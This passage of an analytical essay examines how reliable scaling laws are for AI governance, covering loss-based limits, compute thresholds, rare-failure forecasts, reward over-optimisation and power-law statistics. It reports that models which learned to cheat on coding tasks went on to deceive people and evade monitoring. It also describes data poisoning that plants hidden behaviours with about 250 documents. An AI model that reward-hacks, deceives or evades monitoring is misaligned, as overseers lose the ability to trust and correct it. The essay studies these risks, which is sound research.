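If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, the second step would take about 5 months with the lower floor and 17 months with the higher one. Laboratories that agreed on a limit of 0.69 would therefore not know how long they had to develop better monitoring.

### Models with the same loss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

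First, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loss values in the table come from *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, an article in the Chinese column 极客慢生活 (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
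| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show a smaller mismatch between loss and score. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The table also contains some evidence in favour of loss. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack the training in long reasoning that o1 and o3 received, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Loss may therefore rank models reasonably well when their later training is similar. But later training changed a great deal. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would probably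 have allowed most of the progress made in those years.

Since then the mismatch has reversed. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, while measures of capability have not accelerated nearly as much. There is no agreed explanation, but one possibility is the choice of test text. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI measured its losses on computer code. Newer models train more on code, so their loss on it could fall faster than their general ability rises. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) had already warned in *Paloma* against assuming that perplexity on one kind of text extends to others.

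Comparisons between companies are harder still. Companies use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. If one tokenizer splits a phrase into two tokens, each with a loss of 0.9, and another treats it as a single token, the same prediction has a loss of 1.8 per token under the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this problem, but companies would still have to agree on a secret test text that none of them had trained on.

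### Raising the loss on purpose

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could raise the loss without weakening the model. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, changes to the training method could do this at almost no cost.

Suppose a model correctly gives one token a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent, for an average loss of 0.325. If the developer halves the scores that go into the softmax, the probabilities become 75 and 25 percent and the loss rises to 0.398. The model still ranks the tokens in the same order, and the developer can double the scores again after the inspection. An inspector could catch this trick by trying different scalings, but other tricks would be harder to undo. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z and so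 has infinite perplexity, however capable it is.

Nobody had a reason to do any of this when OpenAI collected its figures. Developers then wanted to lower loss, so a high loss was good evidence of a weaker base model. Under a limit, a high loss could also mean that the developer had wanted it high.

The third objection is that companies would shift their effort elsewhere. If a limit covered only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic research from November 2025, which 极客慢生活 describes, found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in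 other situations. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that laboratories could use the time spent waiting at a limit to find better training methods. Progress might then be very fast once the limit was lifted.

Kaplan would therefore track three other things alongside loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but they are harder to measure and have no scaling law as regular as the one for loss, so the choice of measure is partly a tradeoff between precision and relevance.

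### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. The sample was 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity on text newer than its training data, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a straight-line relation

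ECI score = constant + u × log-perplexity + v × release date

The constant v, the yearly gain among models with the same perplexity, was 6.9 points (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress would remain if perplexity stayed fixed. A 20-point gain, the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would then take 2.9 years instead of 1.5.

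Measuring perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture of other texts hardly changed the result. That makes it less likely that OpenAI's use of code explains the mismatch between its losses and capabilities, although the sample included none of OpenAI's leading models.

Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and doubts whether the estimate would carry over to the leading closed models. The slowdown could be smaller than half because the developers of these 19 models were free to improve pretraining as well. A limit would be an intervention in Woodward's sense. Unable to improve pretraining, developers would put more compute and more researchers into reinforcement learning, and v would probably rise. Ivanov notes that halving the speed of progress might still be worth a lot, but a government that counted on it would be relying on a correlation from a period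 without limits.

### Thresholds for training compute

Existing laws use training compute, a cruder measure than loss. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold and also counts the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

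By the usual estimate, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the European threshold. Reaching the American threshold would take about eight times as many, for example with 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion tokens.

Compute thresholds rely on two assumptions, that models trained with more compute are more capable and that this relation changes slowly enough for a fixed number to remain useful. There is good evidence for the first assumption when the training recipe stays the same, but the recipe also matters, since Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher with nearly the same compute. There is much less reason to believe the second. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now will take 10^25 in just over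 two years.

According to Kaplan's reply, as reported by Radar Digital, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. A rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would have missed several of the world's most capable models.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that nobody intended them to measure capability exactly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends them as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Compute suits this role because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A filter can flag many harmless models and still be useful, provided it misses few dangerous ones. Kaplan's figures are a problem even for this more modest claim, at least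 for a threshold of 10^26.

The European law partly addresses this. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms improve and can designate a model below it, while the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. These provisions make the law less dependent on the regularity, but they work only if officials find out about a capable model by some means other than the threshold.

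### Forecasts of rare failures

A failure that occurs once in a million queries has a 0.5 percent chance of appearing in a test of 5,000 queries. If users then send a billion queries, it will happen about a thousand times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from small tests.

For each test query, their method estimates the probability p that the model produces the harmful output, even if p is tiny and no failure has occurred. When the output is a specific piece of text, the researchers can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to that text's tokens. For broader kinds of behaviour, they estimate p by sampling many answers to the same query.

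Most queries have a negligible p, so the forecast depends on the few with the highest values. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, implies that the tails of many different distributions have similar shapes. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each score. In the tail, the points lie close to a straight line, which they extend to larger numbers of queries. For the worst of n queries, this is equivalent to

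−log p ∝ n^−k

where k depends on the slope of the line. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's programming scores has the same form, with compute in place of the number of queries.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful output. The table shows the forecast for the worst query in larger samples, for two possible values of k.

| Number of queries | k = 0.2 | k = 0.1 |
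|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 42% | 3% |

A test with no failures can therefore imply a serious risk in deployment. But the forecast depends heavily on the slope, which comes from the few most extreme queries. At a million queries, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 30.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, including for instructions on making dangerous chemicals. Of their forecasts of the risk from the worst query, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value. Although about one in seven missed by more than that, the forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, since the alternative is often to assume that a failure nobody has seen will not happen.

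These errors come from experiments in which the test queries and the later queries had the same source. Real users' queries may be quite different from those in the test. If one query in 100,000 comes from a skilled attacker, a test with 5,000 typical queries has about a 95 percent chance of containing none. The straight line then describes the tail for ordinary users, and fitting it more carefully will not reveal the attackers. Broken scaling laws present the same difficulty, because data from before a break did not show that it was coming. Attackers also learn from one another, so a query that works once may soon become common. A developer can reduce the problem by including attacks in the test and updating the forecast with real queries after release, but for the most harmful behaviours, an update after the first failure may come too late.

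### Optimising against an imperfect reward

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Because the reward model is imperfect, raising its score eventually makes the answers worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, asked whether the decline follows a predictable curve. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the "gold" reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised a language model against one of these proxies at a time, and measured how the gold reward changed.

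Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's outputs have moved from where they started. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, and another for reinforcement learning:

Best-of-n: gold reward = d·(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d·(α − β·log d)

The constant α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. In the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more would raise the proxy's score and lower the gold reward. Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the decline.

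This suggests that a developer could calculate when to stop. Within the experiment, the evidence for the curve's shape is good, because the best-of-n formula was chosen using values of n up to 1,000 and also fitted results for n up to 60,000. But the gold reward was a neural network similar in design to the proxies. The formulas describe how one network's scores differ from another's, and people's judgements may differ from a network's scores in other ways. A developer who used the formula with the wrong constants would also get no warning, because the proxy score, the only one available during training, keeps rising past the peak.

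Later work supports the general pattern more than the particular formulas. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall with methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the outcome depends on how often a reward model makes extreme errors. If such errors are common enough, a language model can earn an arbitrarily high score without becoming more useful, while its KL divergence from its starting point, which Gao and colleagues used to measure optimisation, stays small. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not seem to have errors of this kind, but they saw no guarantee that the same would be true of future rewards.

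### The number of poisoned documents

Some safety arguments rely on a regularity that nobody has measured. One such argument concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data to give it a hidden behaviour. Researchers had commonly assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the data. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning them would then take more documents.

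Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stayed near 250 at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. If attacks had required a constant share of the training data, the largest models would have needed over 5,000 poisoned documents.

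The finding removes a reason to think that growth alone protects models from poisoning. But it covers only about a twentyfold range of model sizes and a few simple behaviours. Leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody should assume without testing that the number of poisoned documents needed stays at 250 for them.

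## What evidence each use should require

How much evidence a regularity needs depends on what people use it for. The table applies the physicists' six tests for a universality class to the main cases so far. A dash means the test does not apply or the studies discussed above did not run it.

| Regularity | Shared exponents | Relations among exponents | Data collapse | Mechanism | Boundaries and corrections | Predictions before measurement |
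|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids and uniaxial magnets | Yes, within about 2% | Yes | Five fluids | Renormalization group | Mostly known | Yes |
| Titius–Bode rule | No | – | – | Only for rough spacing | None stated | Ceres, but not Neptune |
| Dennard scaling | Derived | Derived | – | Constant electric fields | Leakage, noted in 1974 | Yes |
| Double descent | – | – | – | Derived for linear regression | Partly known | Shift of the peak |
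| Language-model loss | Disputed | Partly | Within model families | Several rival theories | Partly known | Chinchilla, GPT-4 |
| Equal steps per layer | No, the factor varies | – | – | Linear classifiers only | None stated | None |
| Shared representations | – | – | – | Proposed | Depend on the measure | Words left out of a fit |
| Scores on tasks | Vary by task | – | Against loss, with fixed data | Partly the scoring | Found only by fitting | GPT-4, on selected problems |
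| METR's time horizon | Doubling time changed | – | – | None | Unknown | Forecast too low |
| Reward over-optimisation | Constants vary | – | – | Errors in the proxy | Rare extreme errors | Larger samples of answers |
| Rare harmful outputs | Vary by behaviour | – | – | Extreme-value theory | Same source of queries | Mostly within a factor of ten |

Only the fluids and magnets pass all six tests. Deep learning does best in the last column, mostly when the training recipe stays the same. A regularity can therefore predict well without being universal. Chinchilla's success, for example, did not require other model families to share its exponents.

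The columns for relations among exponents and for data collapse have the fewest entries. For loss, the main check on the relations is that the refitted exponents for size and data imply nearly the same growth in the best model size as Hoffmann and colleagues estimated directly. This agreement is encouraging, but the estimates come from overlapping training runs. The check also cannot distinguish two exponents of 0.28 from two of 0.37, because any two equal exponents make the best size grow as the square root of compute.

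Most rows have some kind of mechanism, but it often applies to a simpler system, such as linear regression, than the one people care about. The mechanism for rare harmful outputs does apply to the system people care about, although real use may differ from the test.

### Power laws and their rivals

Statisticians have a stricter procedure than drawing a line on logarithmic axes. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) examined claims that quantities such as city and earthquake sizes follow power laws, meaning that the share of cases with size x is proportional to x^−α. They generated 10,000 artificial values with α = 2.5 and tried to recover the exponent. Fitting a straight line to a histogram gave between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on how they grouped the values. Maximum likelihood, which finds the exponent that makes the data most probable, gave 2.5.

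Maximum likelihood returns an exponent even for data that do not follow a power law, so Clauset and colleagues add two steps. First, they generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and calculate p, the share that fit it worse than the real data do. If p is 0.1 or less, they reject the power law. Second, they compare the power law with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. They applied this procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought followed power laws, and found that some were consistent with a power law but that it could be ruled out for others.

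Passing the test is weak evidence when data are scarce, so the comparison with alternatives matters. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) explains that a small sample can rarely rule out a power law, even if the data come from a different distribution.

These methods concern how often different values occur, whereas a scaling law relates two measured quantities, such as compute and loss. Their formulas therefore don't apply to scaling laws, but researchers can follow the same steps. They can state where the power law is supposed to begin, repeat some runs with different seeds to see whether the fit's errors are larger than the noise, and fit other plausible curves to the same points.

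Researchers also disagree about what a good power-law fit implies. Physics World's *pondering the power law* explains that people look for power laws because, if earthquakes and measles outbreaks share one, something similar may drive both. This reasoning worked for phase transitions. Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter argued in 2012 that it seldom works elsewhere, because many different processes can produce the same power law. For example, the sum of many heavy-tailed quantities tends to follow one, whatever the quantities are. Stumpf and Porter therefore asked for a mechanism as well as a fit, and suggested as a rule of thumb that the power law should hold over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes.

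Scaling laws for loss can meet that rule on the horizontal axis but not on the vertical one. If the reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −1/6, reducing it a hundredfold takes 10^12 times as much compute. With an exponent of −0.1, it takes 10^20 times as much. The rule is only a rough guide, so it would be unreasonable to reject every scaling law for failing it. But rival curves are hard to separate partly because the loss changes so little over the range of compute that is practical to measure.

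### The dispute over scale-free networks

Deep learning researchers could learn from a long argument about universality in network science. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert found that the number of links per node seemed to follow a power law in three very different networks. They proposed that this happens because new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. Researchers soon reported such "scale-free" networks almost everywhere.

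Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life. Their procedure favored the power law in some respects, since they compared it with alternatives only on the part of each distribution that looked most like a power law. Even so, only 4 percent of the data sets met their strictest definition, which required a power law that was plausible, covered at least 50 nodes, had an exponent between 2 and 3, and did no worse than the alternatives. Forty-nine percent did not meet even the weakest definitions. The log-normal fitted better than the power law in 48 percent of cases and worse in 12 percent.

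Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, had responded to an earlier version of this work. They argued that expecting a pure power law from a real network is like expecting Newton's laws to give equally clean results with friction. They allowed the share of nodes with degree above k to be

ℓ(k)·k^−α

where ℓ(k) is any function that changes slowly enough at large k, such as a logarithm. On this definition, 49 percent of the undirected networks in their own collection had power-law degrees. They also pointed out that the standard mathematical model of preferential linking does not produce a pure power law, so a strict test could reject the very mechanism that made the idea famous.

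This is a fair objection, but the looser definition describes only what happens as k grows without limit, so Voitalov and colleagues explain that no hypothesis test on a finite network can confirm or refute it. They instead checked whether three estimators agreed that the exponent was below 5, a threshold they call arbitrary. A broken scaling law with no limit on the number of breaks is hard to refute for a similar reason. Physicists also allow deviations from pure power laws, but their theory specifies how quickly the deviations must shrink.

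The share of networks counted as scale-free also depends on small choices in the definition. One data set can contain several networks, such as the layers of a transport system, and Broido and Clauset's weaker definitions required at least half of them to qualify. In *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence*, van der Hoorn, Voitalov and colleagues (2020) imagined that every data set has two layers and exactly one is scale-free. Every data set would then count as scale-free if the rule were "at least 50 percent", but none would if it were "more than 50 percent".

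Another reply, *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019), used finite-size scaling, a method from physics. It took random samples of nodes from each network and checked whether the smaller networks were related to the whole as the method predicts. Many networks passed, both model and real. The physicists' test can disagree with the statisticians' test because it examines how a network changes with size, while the statisticians' test checks whether one finite sample fits a formula.

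Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, thinks that the two camps mean different things by "scale-free". One means an ideal network that keeps growing by the same process, and the other means the network in the data. The difference matters in practice. An epidemic can always reach a large fraction of a scale-free network if the exponent is below 3, according to a well-known theorem, but the theorem applies only to infinite networks. Holme thinks that for most purposes it matters more whether a distribution has a heavy tail than whether the tail is exactly a power law. A health official deciding whom to vaccinate first, for example, mainly needs to know that a few people have very many contacts.

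### Judging a fit by its predictions

A scaling law's predictions are usually more valuable than its fit to old runs. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) show in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* that the law that fits best can differ considerably from the one that predicts best. They trained an image model on up to 500 million examples and measured its error on a new classification task. An exponent of −0.24 fitted these results best, but −0.40 gave the best predictions for 1 to 2 billion examples. With the first exponent, a tenfold increase in data leaves 58 percent of the reducible error, compared with 40 percent for the second.

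One reason is that small training sets may not yet be in the range where the power law holds. At first a model does little better than guessing, and then its error falls quickly before settling into a power law. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore proposed the formula

(error − floor) / (guessing error − error)^α = β·x^c

where x is the amount of data, c is the exponent, and α and β are constants. With α = 0 this is the usual power law plus a floor. A positive α lets the curve start flat, near the error of random guessing. The formula predicted held-out results more accurately than three simpler ones across a wide range of tasks.

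However, most of these tests covered only a doubling, because each curve was fitted to the lower half of the data range and tested on the upper half. Someone who wants to predict how a model with 100 times the compute will perform needs a held-out test over a similar range. Held-out points also become part of the fit if a researcher chooses an exponent because it predicts them well. Lourie and colleagues avoided this by using one group of larger models to check their law and a still larger model for the final test.

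Researchers often cannot check another group's published fit. Of the 51 scaling papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 described how they fitted their curves, 19 provided analysis code and 17 provided scores or saved models. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or training operations, although that choice was one of the main causes of the error in the 2020 scaling law. Most papers that gave the number of data points had used fewer than 50. Li and colleagues propose a checklist covering the formula, the training runs, the data taken from them and the fitting method. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) warns that the fitting algorithm, its starting values and how errors are measured can all change the conclusions. Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover Hoffmann and colleagues' data from the colours in a chart, so the mistake they found could easily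 have been missed.

A forecast also needs an interval. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* trains a network on many artificial scaling curves, some with several breaks, to estimate a range of likely continuations for a real one. This helps when the data are ambiguous, as when a flat curve could mean that a model has reached its limit or that it is about to improve. But if a curve is falling at the last observation, the method assumes that no further break will come, because its designers thought such breaks too hard to predict. The interval for such a curve therefore covers noise and uncertainty about the current trend, but not the possibility of a new trend.

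### Three uses of one set of runs

Suppose a developer trains five models and measures the percentage of 1,000 computer security tasks that each one fails. The smallest model takes 1 unit of compute to train and the largest takes 10,000. The developer hopes to train a model with 1 million units. The table compares the measured failure percentages with four curves, where x is compute: 90·x^−0.097, 10 + 80·x^−0.108, 20 + 70·x^−0.13 and 30 + 60·x^−0.167.

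| Compute | Measured failures | Pure power law | Floor at 10% | Floor at 20% | Floor at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% | 71% |
| 100 | 58% | 58% | 59% | 58% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 46% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 41% | 37% | 40% | 41% | 43% |
| 1 million | | 24% | 28% | 32% | 36% |

**Choosing a training setting.** The developer has to choose between two learning-rate schedules for its next run, which will use 30,000 units of compute. All the models in the table used the first schedule. With the second, the models at 1,000 and 10,000 units failed 52 and 45 percent of the tasks, which is 4 points worse at both sizes. A local fit is enough here because the developer needs to know only that the gap will not reverse when compute triples. It can choose the first schedule without knowing which of the four curves is right. If that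 choice is wrong, the developer wastes some compute and can switch schedules in the following run.

**Forecasting a capability.** The developer wants to know how well the million-unit model will do. All four curves pass within about a point of the first three measurements, which is less than the standard error of roughly 1.5 points on a test of this size, so the two largest models can serve as a held-out test. The larger of these has 100 times as many units as the third model, and the target has 100 times as many again. The pure power law misses the result at 10,000 units by 4 points, more than twice the standard error. The other three curves remain plausible, and they predict a success rate of 64 to 72 percent for the million-unit model. This range reflects the uncertainty better than the middle curve's 68 percent, but it still assumes that the trend does not break.

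**Arguing that a model is safe.** Suppose the developer's safeguards are adequate only if the model succeeds on less than 80 percent of the tasks. The forecast of 64 to 72 percent is below that limit, but it describes models trained in the usual way, and someone might train the finished model further on security tasks. The developer tests this and finds that extra training raises the success rate by 6 points at 100 units, 8 at 1,000 and 10 at 10,000. If that pattern continues, it will add 14 points at 1 million units, for a total of 78 to 86 percent. Most of that range is above the limit, so the safety argument fails even if the original forecast is sound.

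A run with 30,000 units is easier to defend. Even if the exponent doubled immediately after the last measurement, the least favourable of the three remaining curves would predict a 67 percent success rate. Extra training would raise that by about 11 points, to 78 percent. Without a break, the expected rate after extra training is 70 to 75 percent, so the developer could agree in advance to pause if the model exceeds 75 percent. The developer would also have to state the conditions under which the argument holds, such as the same mix of training data and no new tools. If the developer later connects the model to better hacking software, it has to repeat the tests.

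This caution takes extra compute. Going from 10,000 to 1 million units in five steps, each larger by the same factor, would require four intermediate runs, which together would use about 65 percent as much compute as the final one. A well-tested mechanism could justify longer steps. The developer in this example doesn't have one, so it has to rely on a margin and frequent measurements.

### How strict to be

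Simon and colleagues argue that physicists often found laws, such as Kepler's and Ohm's, before they could explain them. On this view, the lack of a complete theory is normal for a young science, and theorists can use regularities to identify what needs explaining.

Their paper includes a good example of this from deep learning. The sharpness of a network is the curvature of its loss in the steepest direction. When researchers trained networks on all the data at once with a learning rate η, sharpness usually rose to about 2/η and stayed near that value. This number comes from the case of a valley with curvature h, where each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the bottom and ends up further away than it started. Researchers described the pattern in 2021, and a year later others explained why training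 stays near this boundary instead of failing. The initial rise in sharpness is still unexplained for realistic networks.

Simon and colleagues also see universal behaviour. For example, image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise. But their position is more modest than the comparison with physics might suggest. They acknowledge that no theory can reliably predict scaling exponents in advance, and that most measurable quantities in a network follow no simple law. They consider it an open problem which models learn the same representations, and they want the limits of any theory to be stated.

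Critics can object that the historical argument considers only the patterns that succeeded. The Titius–Bode rule also came before any theory, and people remember Kepler's laws differently because Newton later explained them. Many good laws began as unexplained patterns, but we can't infer from this what share of unexplained patterns become good laws. The word "universality" adds to the problem because in deep learning it often means only that systems behave similarly.

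Deep learning researchers can run experiments that astronomers could not, which is the best reply to the critics. Nobody could build another solar system to test the Titius–Bode rule, which survived for 80 years. Researchers can change a network's data or design and measure every weight, and they corrected the 2020 scaling law within two years. This advantage is smaller for the largest models, which developers can rarely afford to train twice.

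Pragmatists think that most decisions require neither a universal law nor a complete explanation. Simon and colleagues themselves defend "local theories" of small parts of training. One of these specifies how the initial weights and learning rates should change as a network gets wider, so that the best base learning rate stays nearly the same. Developers can then tune a narrow network, with less compute, and reuse the setting in a wide one. This method is useful even though the mathematics strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

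Waiting for a mechanism can also leave developers with worse methods. A developer in 2022 who refused to use Hoffmann and colleagues' results until someone derived the exponents would still be waiting, and would have had to choose model sizes by the older rule or by guessing. The older rule was also a local fit, and developers wasted a lot of compute by following it, but better measurements corrected the mistake without a theory. The pragmatists therefore seem to be right about choices that a developer can revise.

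Their case is weaker for safety. They are right that someone has to decide whether to train a model, and that a regularity with a wide margin is a better guide than intuition alone. But nobody knows how wide the margin should be without some idea of how the regularity might fail. The developer in the example allowed for a doubling of the exponent, but nothing in its data showed that this was the worst case. Dennard's group was in a better position because it knew in advance to watch leakage.
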